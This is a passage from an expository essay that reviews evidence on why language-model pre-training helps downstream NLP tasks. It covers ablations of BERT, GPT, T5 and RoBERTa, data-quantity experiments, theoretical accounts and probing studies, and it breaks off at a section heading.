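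T5's gains were even larger on some other benchmarks. On SQuAD, exact match rose from 50.3 to 80.9, and the SuperGLUE average rose from 53.0 to 71.4. In ReCoRD, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, the system fills a gap in a statement about a news article. F1 on this task rose from 20.3 to 69.1, even though it has about 100,000 labelled examples.

Chance can't explain differences of this size. Raffel and colleagues pre-trained and fine-tuned their standard T5 ten times from different random starting points, and the standard deviation of its scores was 0.24 points on GLUE and 0.34 on SQuAD. Scores varied much more on a few small tasks. On COPA, which asks for the likely cause or effect of an event, pre-training raised accuracy from 62.0% to 66.2%, but the standard deviation was 2.7 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

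A better objection is that nobody would have used these networks without pre-training. A large Transformer trained from scratch is a poor choice for a few thousand labelled examples, or even 100,000. Without pre-training, T5 had an F1 of 62.0 on SQuAD, while the specialised model that Peters and colleagues used scored 81.1 before they added ELMo. (The comparison is rough because the scores come from different parts of the benchmark.) ELMo raised the specialised model's F1 by 4.7 points, whereas pre-training raised T5's by 26.8. Similarly, GPT scored 14.8 points lower without pre-training, but with it GPT was only 1.1 points ahead of the best specialised systems in BERT's comparison table.

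The ablations therefore show how much a large general-purpose network depends on pre-training, but not how much worse the field would have done without it. That loss would probably have been a good deal smaller. The specialised systems don't provide a clean comparison either, because they usually started from pre-trained word vectors and some used ELMo.

Radford and colleagues also tested whether GPT's success came from the Transformer by giving an LSTM the same pre-training and fine-tuning. Both pre-training and the choice of network mattered, but pre-training mattered more overall. The pre-trained LSTM averaged 69.1, which was 5.6 points below GPT but 9.2 above the Transformer without pre-training. On MNLI, however, the Transformer without pre-training beat the pre-trained LSTM by 2 points.

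### How much of the network has to be transferred

Ruder criticised word vectors for initialising only a network's first layer. To see what the other layers add, Radford and colleagues copied different numbers of pre-trained layers into the network before fine-tuning it. The token vectors alone helped, and each additional layer helped further, with a benefit of up to 9% on MNLI when they copied everything.

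Devlin and colleagues found much the same when they used BERT to identify names in news text. They froze the smaller BERT and trained a small LSTM on vectors from various layers. F1 on the development set was 91.0 with only the first layer's vectors, which don't depend on context, and 96.1 with vectors from the last four layers. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 96.4. So on this task most of the benefit over plain word vectors came from the deeper layers, and fine-tuning them added little.

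Pre-training also seems to make large networks usable on small datasets. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters would ordinarily memorise a few thousand examples. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT in several sizes on the same text. On MRPC, which has about 3,600 labelled examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with 3 layers to 86.7% with 12 and 87.8% with 24. This was new, since earlier experiments with frozen features had found mixed results or no benefit from larger networks.

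### When labelled data are plentiful

Raffel and colleagues included translation from English to French to see what happens when labelled data are abundant. The labelled examples here are sentences with human translations, and this dataset has tens of millions of them. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Translation from English | Without pre-training | With pre-training | Standard deviation |
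|---|---|---|---|
| To Romanian | 24.04 | 27.65 | 0.11 |
| To German | 25.86 | 26.98 | 0.11 |
| To French | 39.77 | 39.82 | 0.09 |

The gain from pre-training shrinks as the number of translated sentences grows, from Romanian, which has the fewest, to French, which has by far the most. The gain for French is 0.05 points, about half a standard deviation, which is too small to be evidence that pre-training helped French.

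The obvious interpretation of the experiment is that pre-training substitutes for labelled data and adds nothing once there are enough labels. I think that's broadly right, but the experiment has two weaknesses.

T5 was pre-trained only on English before it learned to translate English into French. Pre-training on French text might have helped more. English pre-training did help with translation into Romanian, presumably because T5 had already learned to process the English input, but it couldn't have taught T5 much about producing Romanian or French sentences.

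Second, the pre-trained network had three times as much training in total, with 524,288 steps of pre-training and 262,144 of fine-tuning, compared with 262,144 steps for the network without pre-training. More training on translation might have been a better use of the extra steps. In another experiment, Raffel and colleagues replaced the English web text in the first stage with a mixture of labelled tasks, including translation. The score for French was 40.13, higher than with ordinary pre-training.

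Very few tasks have tens of millions of labelled examples. The largest GLUE dataset has about 1% as many, and pre-training still made a big difference on it.

### Comparing pre-training objectives

The experiments so far compare pre-training with nothing. To find out whether it matters what the network has to predict, Devlin and colleagues pre-trained the smaller BERT in several ways on the same text:

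| Pre-training | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens and next-sentence prediction | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Hidden tokens only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, with an LSTM added for fine-tuning | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Removing next-sentence prediction, BERT's second pre-training task, made a clear difference only on QNLI, where the score fell by 3.5 points. On SQuAD the score fell by 0.6. Devlin and colleagues nevertheless described the task as very beneficial for question answering and inference.

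*RoBERTa* (2019) later disputed the value of next-sentence prediction. Yinhan Liu and colleagues retrained BERT with different kinds of input. BERT's original input was a pair of passages, which were consecutive half the time and came from different documents the other half. They compared this with pairs of single sentences, and with continuous text and no next-sentence prediction. Pairs of single sentences did worse, probably because such short inputs teach the network little about long-range connections. Continuous text without next-sentence prediction did as well as the original method or slightly better.

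Liu and colleagues suggested that Devlin and colleagues might have removed the next-sentence task but kept the paired passages. Half the inputs would then still have joined unrelated passages, with no task that made use of the pairing. If so, the 3.5 points lost on QNLI came from a badly matched input format, and next-sentence prediction itself contributed nothing. Many later models dropped the task.

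Training left to right caused a much larger drop, from 87.9 to 77.8 F1 on SQuAD, but a good part of it has little to do with what the network learned in pre-training. A left-to-right network must score "19" as the possible start of an answer without seeing the "October 1512" that follows. Devlin and colleagues added a randomly initialised LSTM that reads in both directions and trained it during fine-tuning, which recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points. Even without the LSTM, the left-to-right network was only 1.8 points behind on MNLI and 0.6 on QNLI, the two larger GLUE tasks in the table.

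In Raffel and colleagues' experiments too, the tokens a network could draw on mattered more than its pre-training task. They compared two networks that had the same size and used the same amount of computation, both pre-trained to continue a text. In the first, every token could draw only on earlier tokens. In the second, input tokens could draw on the whole input, and only output tokens were restricted to earlier ones. The second network scored 79.7 on GLUE and 76.9 on SQuAD, against 73.8 and 53.8 for the first. Switching the second network's pre-training from continuing text to filling in missing tokens added only about 2 points on each benchmark.

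In the standard T5 design, filling in missing text gave better results than language modelling on every benchmark Raffel and colleagues report, by 3.7 points on GLUE and 7.1 on SuperGLUE. They write that it was always better, but their table has a few small exceptions among the other designs. The strictly left-to-right network, for instance, scored 56.5 on SuperGLUE after language modelling and 55.0 after filling in missing text.

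One of the stranger pre-training exercises was to shuffle the tokens of a passage and have the network put them back in order. A network pre-trained this way scored 73.2 on GLUE, by far the lowest of the alternatives but still 7 points higher than one with no pre-training.

The finer details of masking mattered very little. Hiding 10%, 15% or 25% of the tokens gave GLUE scores between 82.8 and 83.3, and hiding half gave 81.3. Hiding runs of about three tokens was slightly better on most benchmarks and made training faster. Raffel and colleagues concluded that one might as well choose among these variants by how much computation they need.

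One variant did raise the score on CoLA, the grammar task, from 53.8 to 60.0. In this variant, the program deleted tokens without leaving any mark in their place. Detecting a missing word is similar to detecting an ungrammatical sentence, so pre-training had in effect trained the network for CoLA.

### BERT, GPT and ELMo under equal conditions

BERT's ablation removed parts of BERT, but it didn't give the older models BERT's other improvements. Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) gave older models those improvements in *On “Scientific Debt” in NLP*. They compare the usual practice, where only the new model gets them, to a drug trial in which patients take the new drug ten times a day and the old one twice.

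They pre-trained versions of all three models on BERT's 3.3 billion words, using BERT's 110-million-parameter Transformer, its tokeniser and the same code. Only the objective and the direction of reading differed. BERT kept its masked objective (without next-sentence prediction), GPT kept its causal one, and ELMo became a pair of causal Transformers, one reading in each direction. Then they fine-tuned every model in full, trying 42 combinations of settings and random starting points for each model on each task.

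| Model | Published GLUE average | Equal conditions, 1 million steps | Equal conditions, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 | not tested |
| GPT | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Two GPT-style models, one in each direction | none | 76.3 | 75.9 |

(These averages use only one of MNLI's two test sets, so they differ a little from those in BERT's own table.)

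BERT's lead over ELMo shrank from 8.8 points to 1.2. Most of the published lead therefore came from the Transformer, the larger body of text and fine-tuning of the whole network. GPT had already used a Transformer and full fine-tuning, so BERT's novelty, the masked objective, accounts for only a small part of that lead.

However, this version of ELMo consists of two full-sized networks, so it has twice as many parameters as BERT and takes twice as much compute to pre-train and run. Devlin and colleagues had already made this objection to combining two one-way models. With the same total compute, BERT would probably have been further ahead.

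The gap between BERT and GPT also shrank, from 4.7 points to 2.6, but I don't trust the second figure because it depends on what looks like a misprint, a score of 87.4 for the GPT-style model on MNLI. That is higher than the larger BERT's 86.7, yet two such models combined got only 83.5, and the right-to-left version got 82.0. If the true score is about 82, GPT's average drops to 74.7 and the gap to BERT is 3.3 points.

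The last column shows the results when Nityasya and colleagues stopped pre-training after a fifth of the usual steps. GPT was then only half a point behind BERT, and the pair of GPT-style models was 1.1 points ahead. They attribute this to masking, which gives BERT fewer predictions to learn from at each step, though BERT catches up with enough training.

This explanation is plausible, though half a point may understate BERT's remaining lead. GPT beat BERT by 3.7 points on RTE, a small and noisy task, and without RTE, BERT's lead after 200,000 steps is about 1 point. The gap narrows by the same amount when RTE is left out at both stages. However, the winning pair again had twice BERT's budget.

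More recent comparisons support both halves of the finding. In 2025, Orion Weller and colleagues trained matched pairs of masked and causal models, with up to a billion parameters, on the same text. The masked models were better at classifying and retrieving texts, and the causal models were better at generating them. Hippolyte Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, also in 2025, found that masked models were generally better on tasks like classification, but causal models learned more from limited data. For a fixed amount of training computation, they got the best results from causal pre-training followed by masked pre-training.

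The causal objective has nevertheless become the standard for large language models. This makes sense because people want models that can write text, such as chat assistants, and there is no simple way to make BERT do that. GLUE doesn't measure this ability, since it only tests whether a model can classify text.

### Pre-training on labelled tasks

Models can also be pre-trained on labelled data. In computer vision, researchers usually pre-trained on millions of labelled photographs, and language researchers could do something similar with existing labelled datasets of text.

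The largest early test is Wang, Hula and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (the first author also led the work on GLUE). They pre-trained the same two-layer LSTM on 19 different tasks and combinations of tasks, froze it, and trained a small model on top for each GLUE task. For comparison, they did the same with an LSTM that they left at its random initial weights. Some of the average scores on the development sets were:

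| What the LSTM was trained on | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 68.2 |
| Replying to comments on Reddit | 66.9 |
| Translation from English to German | 68.1 |
| Translation from English to Russian | 68.4 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 69.1 |
| Each GLUE task's own labels | 69.1 |
| Language modelling | 70.4 |
| All tasks together | 70.4 |

Language modelling was the best single pre-training task, but it scored only 2.2 points higher than using random weights. Scores with random weights had a standard deviation of 0.4. Most of the gain came from CoLA, where the score rose from 16.9 to 30.7. Most of the other pre-training tasks made almost no difference, and the Reddit task lowered the score somewhat.

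This result is compatible with GPT's loss of 14.8 points without pre-training, because the LSTM with random weights received pre-trained input. That input came from the part of ELMo that builds word vectors out of letters, and the small model on top could use these vectors directly, bypassing the LSTM. The experiment therefore measured how much a pre-trained LSTM adds to good word vectors when it has to stay frozen, which in 2019 was not a lot. When the same researchers fine-tuned the whole network, BERT scored 78.8.

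They also tried training BERT on a labelled task between pre-training and final fine-tuning. Using MNLI as this intermediate task raised the average from 78.8 to 79.6. The whole gain came from RTE, a task of the same kind, where the score rose from 69.7% to 76.9%. Most other intermediate tasks made BERT worse. Training on translation into German lowered the average to 73.9, probably because BERT lost some of what it had learned in pre-training.

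Raffel and colleagues gave labelled data a better chance. They pre-trained T5 on all their labelled tasks together, with no unlabelled text, and then fine-tuned it on each one. This is how it compared:

| First stage of training | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| Labelled tasks only | 79.9 | 77.4 | 65.4 |
| Unlabelled text only | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Both | 83.1 | 80.3 | 71.0 |

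On GLUE, training on labelled tasks alone provided about 80% of the benefit of ordinary pre-training. The figure was nearly 90% on SQuAD and two thirds on SuperGLUE. These results are strong, but the labelled mixture included the tasks on which T5 was later tested, along with large sets of translated sentences and news summaries. English has plenty of such data, but the method can't be used for a language with no labelled datasets. Unlabelled text gave better results and is far easier to collect, so there was little reason to prefer labelled data.

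### Self-training and the task's own text

Another way to use unlabelled text is self-training. A researcher trains a model on labelled examples, uses it to label a larger set of unlabelled text, and trains again on the labels it was more confident about. This teaches the model about only one task and can reinforce its mistakes. In 2024, Yiheng Wang, Jiayu Lin and Zuoquan Lin compared self-training with pre-training under the same conditions, on sentiment analysis and natural language inference. Pre-training followed by fine-tuning gave the best results overall, and adding self-training did not improve them.

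A more serious challenge comes from pre-training only on the task's own text. For example, given a dataset of 25,000 labelled film reviews, one can first train the network to predict words in the reviews, ignoring the labels, and then fine-tune it with the labels.

In 2015, Dai and Le nearly halved the error on IMDB by pre-training only on reviews from the dataset itself. In 2022, Kundan Krishna and colleagues tested the idea on modern Transformers, using only the text of each task's training set. On many classification datasets, this worked about as well as pre-training on the much larger collection of books and Wikipedia articles used for BERT. Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta found in 2023 that pre-training on a task's own data also greatly improved Transformers on tests with very long inputs, where they had seemed much worse than newer architectures.

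These results weaken the argument that pre-training works because a huge corpus gives the network knowledge of the world. Krishna and colleagues' networks had no access to outside knowledge, and did better because predicting words gave them a better starting point than random weights. A huge corpus may be unnecessary for someone with one well-defined classification task and a decent amount of text.

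Huge corpora are still useful. Pre-training on a task's own text has to be repeated for every new task, whereas many tasks can share one model pre-trained on a broad corpus. Small datasets, such as RTE with its 2,500 sentence pairs, also contain too little text to teach a network much English. A user who asks a chat assistant about chemistry has no dataset to train it on, so the assistant's knowledge of chemistry must come from a broad corpus.

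T5's results show that pre-training on text related to the task helps even when other text is plentiful. Raffel and colleagues pre-trained the model on several collections for the same number of steps. On MultiRC, a reading test that draws heavily on fiction, the exact-match score rose from 25.8 with general web pages to 50.9 with Wikipedia and novels. On ReCoRD, which uses news articles, it rose from 68.2 with general web pages to 73.7 with text from news sites.

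### How much English text is enough

T5's standard pre-training used about 34 billion tokens from a collection so large that no page came up twice. To find out how much of this variety T5 needed, Raffel and colleagues cut the collection down and repeated what was left, keeping the total amount of training the same:

| Different tokens available | Times repeated | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
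| 34 billion | none | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 72.0 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 64.8 |
| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.3 | 70.9 | 59.3 |
| No pre-training | | 66.2 | 50.3 | 53.0 |

When pre-trained on 134 million tokens, roughly 100 million English words, T5 kept over 90% of the benefit of pre-training on each of three benchmarks, GLUE, SQuAD and SuperGLUE. With 8 million tokens, about the length of 60 to 80 novels, it kept 59% of the benefit on GLUE and two thirds on SQuAD, but only a third on SuperGLUE, whose tasks are harder.

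Raffel and colleagues recommend using as much text as possible. They found signs that T5 was memorising the smaller collections, and they expected this to be a bigger problem for larger networks. Every version in the table also used the same amount of computation, so pre-training on 8 million tokens required as much hardware as pre-training on the full collection.

More text helped when the network was also larger or trained for longer. Training T5 for four times as long on fresh text raised its SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 74.7, and making the network four times as large instead raised the score to 78.0. Raffel and colleagues didn't repeat these runs with less text, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required new text.

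The quality of the text could also matter more than the quantity. Pre-training on 6.1 TB of English web text with hardly any cleaning gave a GLUE score of 81.5, while 17 GB of pages that Reddit users had recommended gave 84.0.

Yian Zhang and colleagues studied the same question in 2021 by pre-training models on different amounts of English, from a million words upwards. The models learned most of the grammatical and semantic features tested from between 10 and 100 million words. Performance on tasks like those in SuperGLUE kept improving into the billions of words. This fits reasonably well with the results for T5, which lost the most performance on SuperGLUE when pre-training text was limited.

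Since 2023, researchers have competed on this problem in the BabyLM Challenge. Its main track limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about as many words as a child hears by early adolescence. In the first round, the best entries scored higher on the organisers' tests than some models trained on far more text. The winning entry in the second round, in 2024, combined masked and causal prediction in one model. These results suggest that better methods can make up for some of the missing text, though entrants could train on the same words many times, which a child can't do.

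### The language of these experiments

The ablations of GPT, BERT, RoBERTa and T5 all used English pre-training text, and so did Nityasya and colleagues, who list this as a limitation of their work. Wang and colleagues used German and Russian only as the output of translation tasks, and then tested every network on English. T5's translation scores are the only results from these studies that measure performance in another language, and the input for those translations was English.

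Raffel and colleagues kept only web pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be in English, because most of their tests were in English.

As far as I can see, the basic finding that a network does better after predicting words in plain text doesn't depend on anything peculiar to English. But Finnish nouns and verbs take many more endings than English ones, so a hundred million words of Finnish contain far more distinct word forms than the same amount of English, and each form appears less often. A network might therefore need more Finnish text to learn as much.

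Some of the practical advice would fail in other languages. One of T5's cleaning rules keeps only lines that end in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. This removes menus and other unwanted text from English pages. Hindi sentences usually end in a vertical bar, the danda, so the rule would also remove most of the good Hindi text.

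## Theory and probing: why predicting words helps with other tasks

Ablations show that networks do better on other tasks after training to predict words, but they don't explain why. It isn't obvious that filling gaps in Wikipedia articles should prepare a network to judge whether a film review is favourable. Some theorists derive the benefit from the statistics of text. Other researchers have looked at how the weights change during fine-tuning, searched the network's internal vectors for information about grammar, or pre-trained networks on text with the grammar destroyed.

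### Classification as sentence completion

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), Nikunj Saunshi, Sadhika Malladi and Sanjeev Arora argue that many classification tasks can be rewritten as sentence completion. For example, if "This film was" is added to the end of a film review, the next word is more likely to be "great" when the review is favourable and "dull" when it is unfavourable. A model that predicts next words well must reflect this difference, so a very simple classifier can use its predictions to tell the two kinds of review apart.

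To make this precise, let $p^*_s$ be the list of true next-word probabilities after a text $s$, and $p_s$ the model's estimates. The classifier gives each word $w$ in the vocabulary a weight $v_w$ and adds up

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_w v_w\,p_s(w)$$

A positive score means "favourable". The main assumption is that the task is "natural", meaning that if the classifier had the true probabilities, some set of weights, none larger than $B$ in size, would achieve an average classification loss of at most $\tau$. A small $\tau$ means that the next word reveals the class, and a small $B$ means that the classifier doesn't have to rely on very improbable words.

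Two more quantities matter. The model's prediction loss (in natural logarithms) is $\varepsilon$ above the lowest loss that any model could achieve. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how well the pre-training text covers the task. If 1% of the pre-training contexts are reviews like those in the task, $\gamma$ is at least 0.01. The theorem is then

$$\text{classification loss}\;\le\;\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

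Since no weight exceeds $B$, errors in the probabilities can change a score by at most $B$ times their total size. Pinsker's inequality limits that total to $\sqrt{2k}$, where $k$ is the model's excess prediction loss on that text. The average of $k$ is $\varepsilon$ over the whole corpus and at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$ over the task's texts.

Suppose that after a favourable review, words like "great" have a total probability of 30%, words like "dull" have 5%, and neutral words have 65%. After an unfavourable review, the first two figures are swapped. If these three groups of words have weights of 4, −4 and 0, the score is $4\times(0.30-0.05)=1$ for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. The hinge loss, a common measure of classification error, is zero when a score is at least 1 on the correct side. In this example, therefore, $\tau=0$ and $B=4$.

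A slightly wrong model might estimate 26% and 9% instead of 30% and 5%. The score would drop to 0.68, which still gives the right answer, with a hinge loss of 0.32. The model's excess prediction loss would be about 0.0135, which puts its perplexity 1.4% above the minimum. If the corpus contained only such reviews, $\gamma$ would be 1, and the theorem would guarantee a classification loss of at most $\sqrt{2\times16\times0.0135}\approx0.66$.

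That guarantee is very weak. The hinge loss is never lower than the error rate, so the theorem rules out only an error rate above 66%, even though the model gets every review right. With $\gamma=0.01$ the limit rises to 6.6, because the model could be making nearly all its mistakes on reviews, and a limit that high excludes nothing. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect better prediction to help with classification, but it can't be used to predict how well a real model will do.

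Saunshi and colleagues also tested the idea on GPT-2, OpenAI's successor to GPT, with film reviews and news articles. A simple classifier did well using only GPT-2's predicted probabilities for a small set of relevant words, and adding a suitable prompt to the text helped. This supports the claim that these tasks are natural in the paper's sense. The researchers also proved a version of the theorem for the much shorter vectors inside a language model. Both versions apply only to classifiers on top of a frozen causal model, so neither covers full fine-tuning or explains how a model can write an essay.

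### Recovering what lies behind the words

In 2021, Colin Wei, Sang Michael Xie and Tengyu Ma offered a theory that applies even to tasks that can't be neatly posed as text completion. They assumed that text comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves through a series of hidden states and produces one word from each. A state might correspond to a topic or to the writer's attitude, and the label of the downstream task depends on these states.

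Suppose there are two states, "praise" and "blame". In the praise state, the missing word is "good" 60% of the time, "bad" 10% and "film" 30%. In the blame state, the figures for "good" and "bad" are swapped. If a model predicts these probabilities perfectly and gives "good" 50%, "bad" 20% and "film" 30%, its predictions imply an 80% probability of praise, since $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.1=0.5$. A linear classifier can recover that 80% from the predicted word probabilities.

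This works only if different states produce words with different frequencies. If praise and blame produced the same words equally often, nobody could recover the state from the predictions. In general, no state's word frequencies can be a weighted sum of those of other states, so there can't be more states than words in the vocabulary. Wei and colleagues found that a weaker condition is enough for prompt tuning, which trains a few extra vectors placed in front of the text and leaves the network frozen. They got stronger guarantees when they added a long-term memory to the process, because a memory that influences many words is easier to recover than a state that influences one.

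The results held on artificial text generated by hidden Markov models. Real text has longer and more complicated dependencies, and no real model predicts it perfectly.

A third theory estimates how many labels pre-training saves. Zhao, Chen and Du (2023), in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*, compare learning from $m$ labelled examples alone with first pre-training on $n$ examples. The error above the best achievable shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ without pre-training and $1/(\tilde\nu\sqrt{n})$ with it, where $\tilde\nu$ measures how diverse the words to be predicted are. If $n$ is a million times $m$, and we ignore the constants, pre-training has the better rate whenever $\tilde\nu$ exceeds 0.001. This may be one reason predicting words prepares a network for so many tasks, since predicting from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens requires far more distinctions than choosing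 between two or three labels.

All three theories connect success on tasks to success at prediction, but the connection is looser in practice. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, and that models often kept improving on the tasks after their loss had stopped falling. Any bound that depends on the loss alone gives such models the same guarantee. *Connecting Pre-trained Language Model and Downstream Task via Properties of Representation* adds a theoretical counterexample in which a task depends on a simple function of the network's vectors, yet a low prediction loss doesn't guarantee a good result. Something about the network itself, or how gradient descent trains it, must also matter.

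### A better starting point

Large networks can be fine-tuned on small datasets without simply memorising them, perhaps because the pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, tried to see this directly. They trained the larger BERT on four GLUE tasks, starting from either pre-trained or random weights, and then calculated the training loss at points along the straight line between the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the final weights $\theta_1$, and beyond both:

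$$f(\alpha)=J\big(\theta_0+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\alpha=0$ is the start of training and $\alpha=1$ is the end. From pre-trained weights, the loss fell smoothly to a wide, flat minimum. From random weights, the path was rougher and the minimum narrower, and on MRPC, the small paraphrase dataset, the path crossed a hump in the loss. BERT was also hard to overtrain, and its error on new examples hardly changed after twenty more passes through MRPC beyond the usual five.

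They then took the fine-tuned networks and returned eight of the 24 layers at a time to their pre-trained values. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Fine-tuned | Lowest 8 layers reset | Middle 8 reset | Highest 8 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| RTE | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |

Resetting the layers nearest the input did little harm, so most of what the network needed from them was already there after pre-training. Resetting the top layers reduced MNLI to chance. (The test exaggerates the importance of the top layers somewhat, because the output layer had been trained to work with their fine-tuned vectors.)

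The pictures of wide minima are weaker evidence. Each one is a slice through a space with 345 million dimensions, and in 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum look sharp without changing the network's outputs. Pre-training also doesn't guarantee a smooth descent. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) examined failed fine-tuning runs on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, and found that they had ended in a poor valley, separated from the good solution by a barrier.

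Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, put a number on how little has to change. Their method trains only $d$ numbers, $\theta^d$, and uses a fixed random projection $P$ to spread them over all $D$ weights of the network:

$$\theta^D=\theta^D_0+P(\theta^d)$$

It's a bit like controlling a machine with hundreds of millions of dials through a few hundred knobs, each of which turns all the dials by random but fixed amounts. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of knobs that achieves 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. These were the best estimates for MRPC and for QQP, a much larger set of paired questions:

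| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| Larger BERT | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 896 | 896 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 207 | 774 |

Adjusting 207 numbers, less than a kilobyte of data, was enough to adapt the larger RoBERTa to MRPC. The true minimum is probably lower, since each number changes the model in a randomly chosen direction. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured it every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling, although the network never saw those tasks during pre-training. Harder tasks had higher dimensions throughout.

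The 90% threshold makes this result sound more impressive than it is. If full fine-tuning gets 90% of MRPC right, the threshold is 81%, and always answering "same meaning" already gets about 68%. Reaching the threshold therefore requires about 60% of the improvement that full fine-tuning makes over that constant answer. Still, training only 207 numbers, fewer than a millionth of the network's parameters, is enough to reach it.

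This finding helped motivate LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), random projections can work poorly in larger models, and LoRA is a better way to measure how few parameters a task needs. Also in 2026, Morris and colleagues improved a language model's performance on school mathematics by training only 13 parameters.

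In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of pre-trained models, with no further training steps, and counted how often this improved performance on a task. In the Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the proportion of helpful changes rose with size. A change that helped with one task tended to hurt others. By making 5,000 random changes, keeping the best 50 resulting models and taking a vote among their answers, they matched standard reinforcement learning methods on many tasks. Part of the gain came from better formatting of answers, and the voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer.

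A toy experiment in the same paper suggests where these nearby solutions come from. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves such as waves and straight lines, then tried to improve its predictions of a straight line by randomly changing its weights. In an untrained network, small changes did almost nothing. After training on many kinds of curve, some changes produced good straight lines. After training only on straight lines, the network's predictions were already nearly perfect, leaving little to improve. If language works similarly, the variety of ordinary text matters because training on it leaves the network near solutions to many tasks.

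### Looking for grammar inside the network

The optimisation results describe a good starting point but don't identify what the network has learned. Researchers investigate that by probing, which means training a small model to extract a particular kind of information from the network's internal vectors. They keep probes simple so that the probes don't "dig" for information, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) puts it. If a simple probe succeeds, the information was presumably easy to find.

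The best-known example is the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019 to look for sentence structure. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which links join each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased the cat", links join "dog" and "cat" to "chased", so "dog" and "cat" are two steps apart, while the first "the" and "cat" are three steps apart. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) defines this number of steps as the syntactic distance. The probe learns a single matrix $B$ so that the squared distance between two words' transformed vectors

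$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

is as close as possible to their syntactic distance. A simple algorithm then starts with one word and keeps attaching the nearest unattached one until it has rebuilt the tree.

Hewitt and Manning recovered about 80% of the links in English news text from BERT's best layers. Linking every word to its neighbour would get about half of them right. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that the probe's distances can't show what type of relation two words have or which depends on the other.

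Also in 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick asked where in BERT different kinds of information become available. They trained probes on weighted mixtures of its layers, much like ELMo's, and compared the weights. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which phrases refer to the same thing. Older language software did these steps in roughly the same order. The order held only on average, and in individual sentences an early prediction sometimes changed once later layers had taken in more context. Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence in 2022 and found no conclusive support for such a neat order across the layers.

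The main objection to probing is that a probe learns from labelled examples, so with enough capacity it could learn grammar by itself and use the network's vectors only to identify each word. Hewitt and Manning partly addressed this by probing a network with random weights above its word vectors. They recovered only about 60% of the links, so most of the structure must come from training.

In 2019 Hewitt and Percy Liang tested probes with control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the probe to predict these labels. The vectors can't contain the random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels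 has a selectivity of only 4 points, so its 97% is weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech. They found that several popular probes of ELMo had low selectivity, and that simple linear probes were more selective.

Control tasks detect memorisation but not every other shortcut. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested probes on grammatical nonsense sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse than on ordinary English, though usually still better than simple baselines, so they had been relying partly on meaning. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that structural probes are also biased towards linking nearby words.

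Even a perfect probe wouldn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed particular kinds of information from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse its word predictions became. The size of the effect didn't correlate with how easily a probe had found the information. Probing therefore gives good evidence that pre-trained networks represent a lot of English grammar, but much less evidence that this grammar is why they do well on downstream tasks.

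### Taking the grammar out of the text

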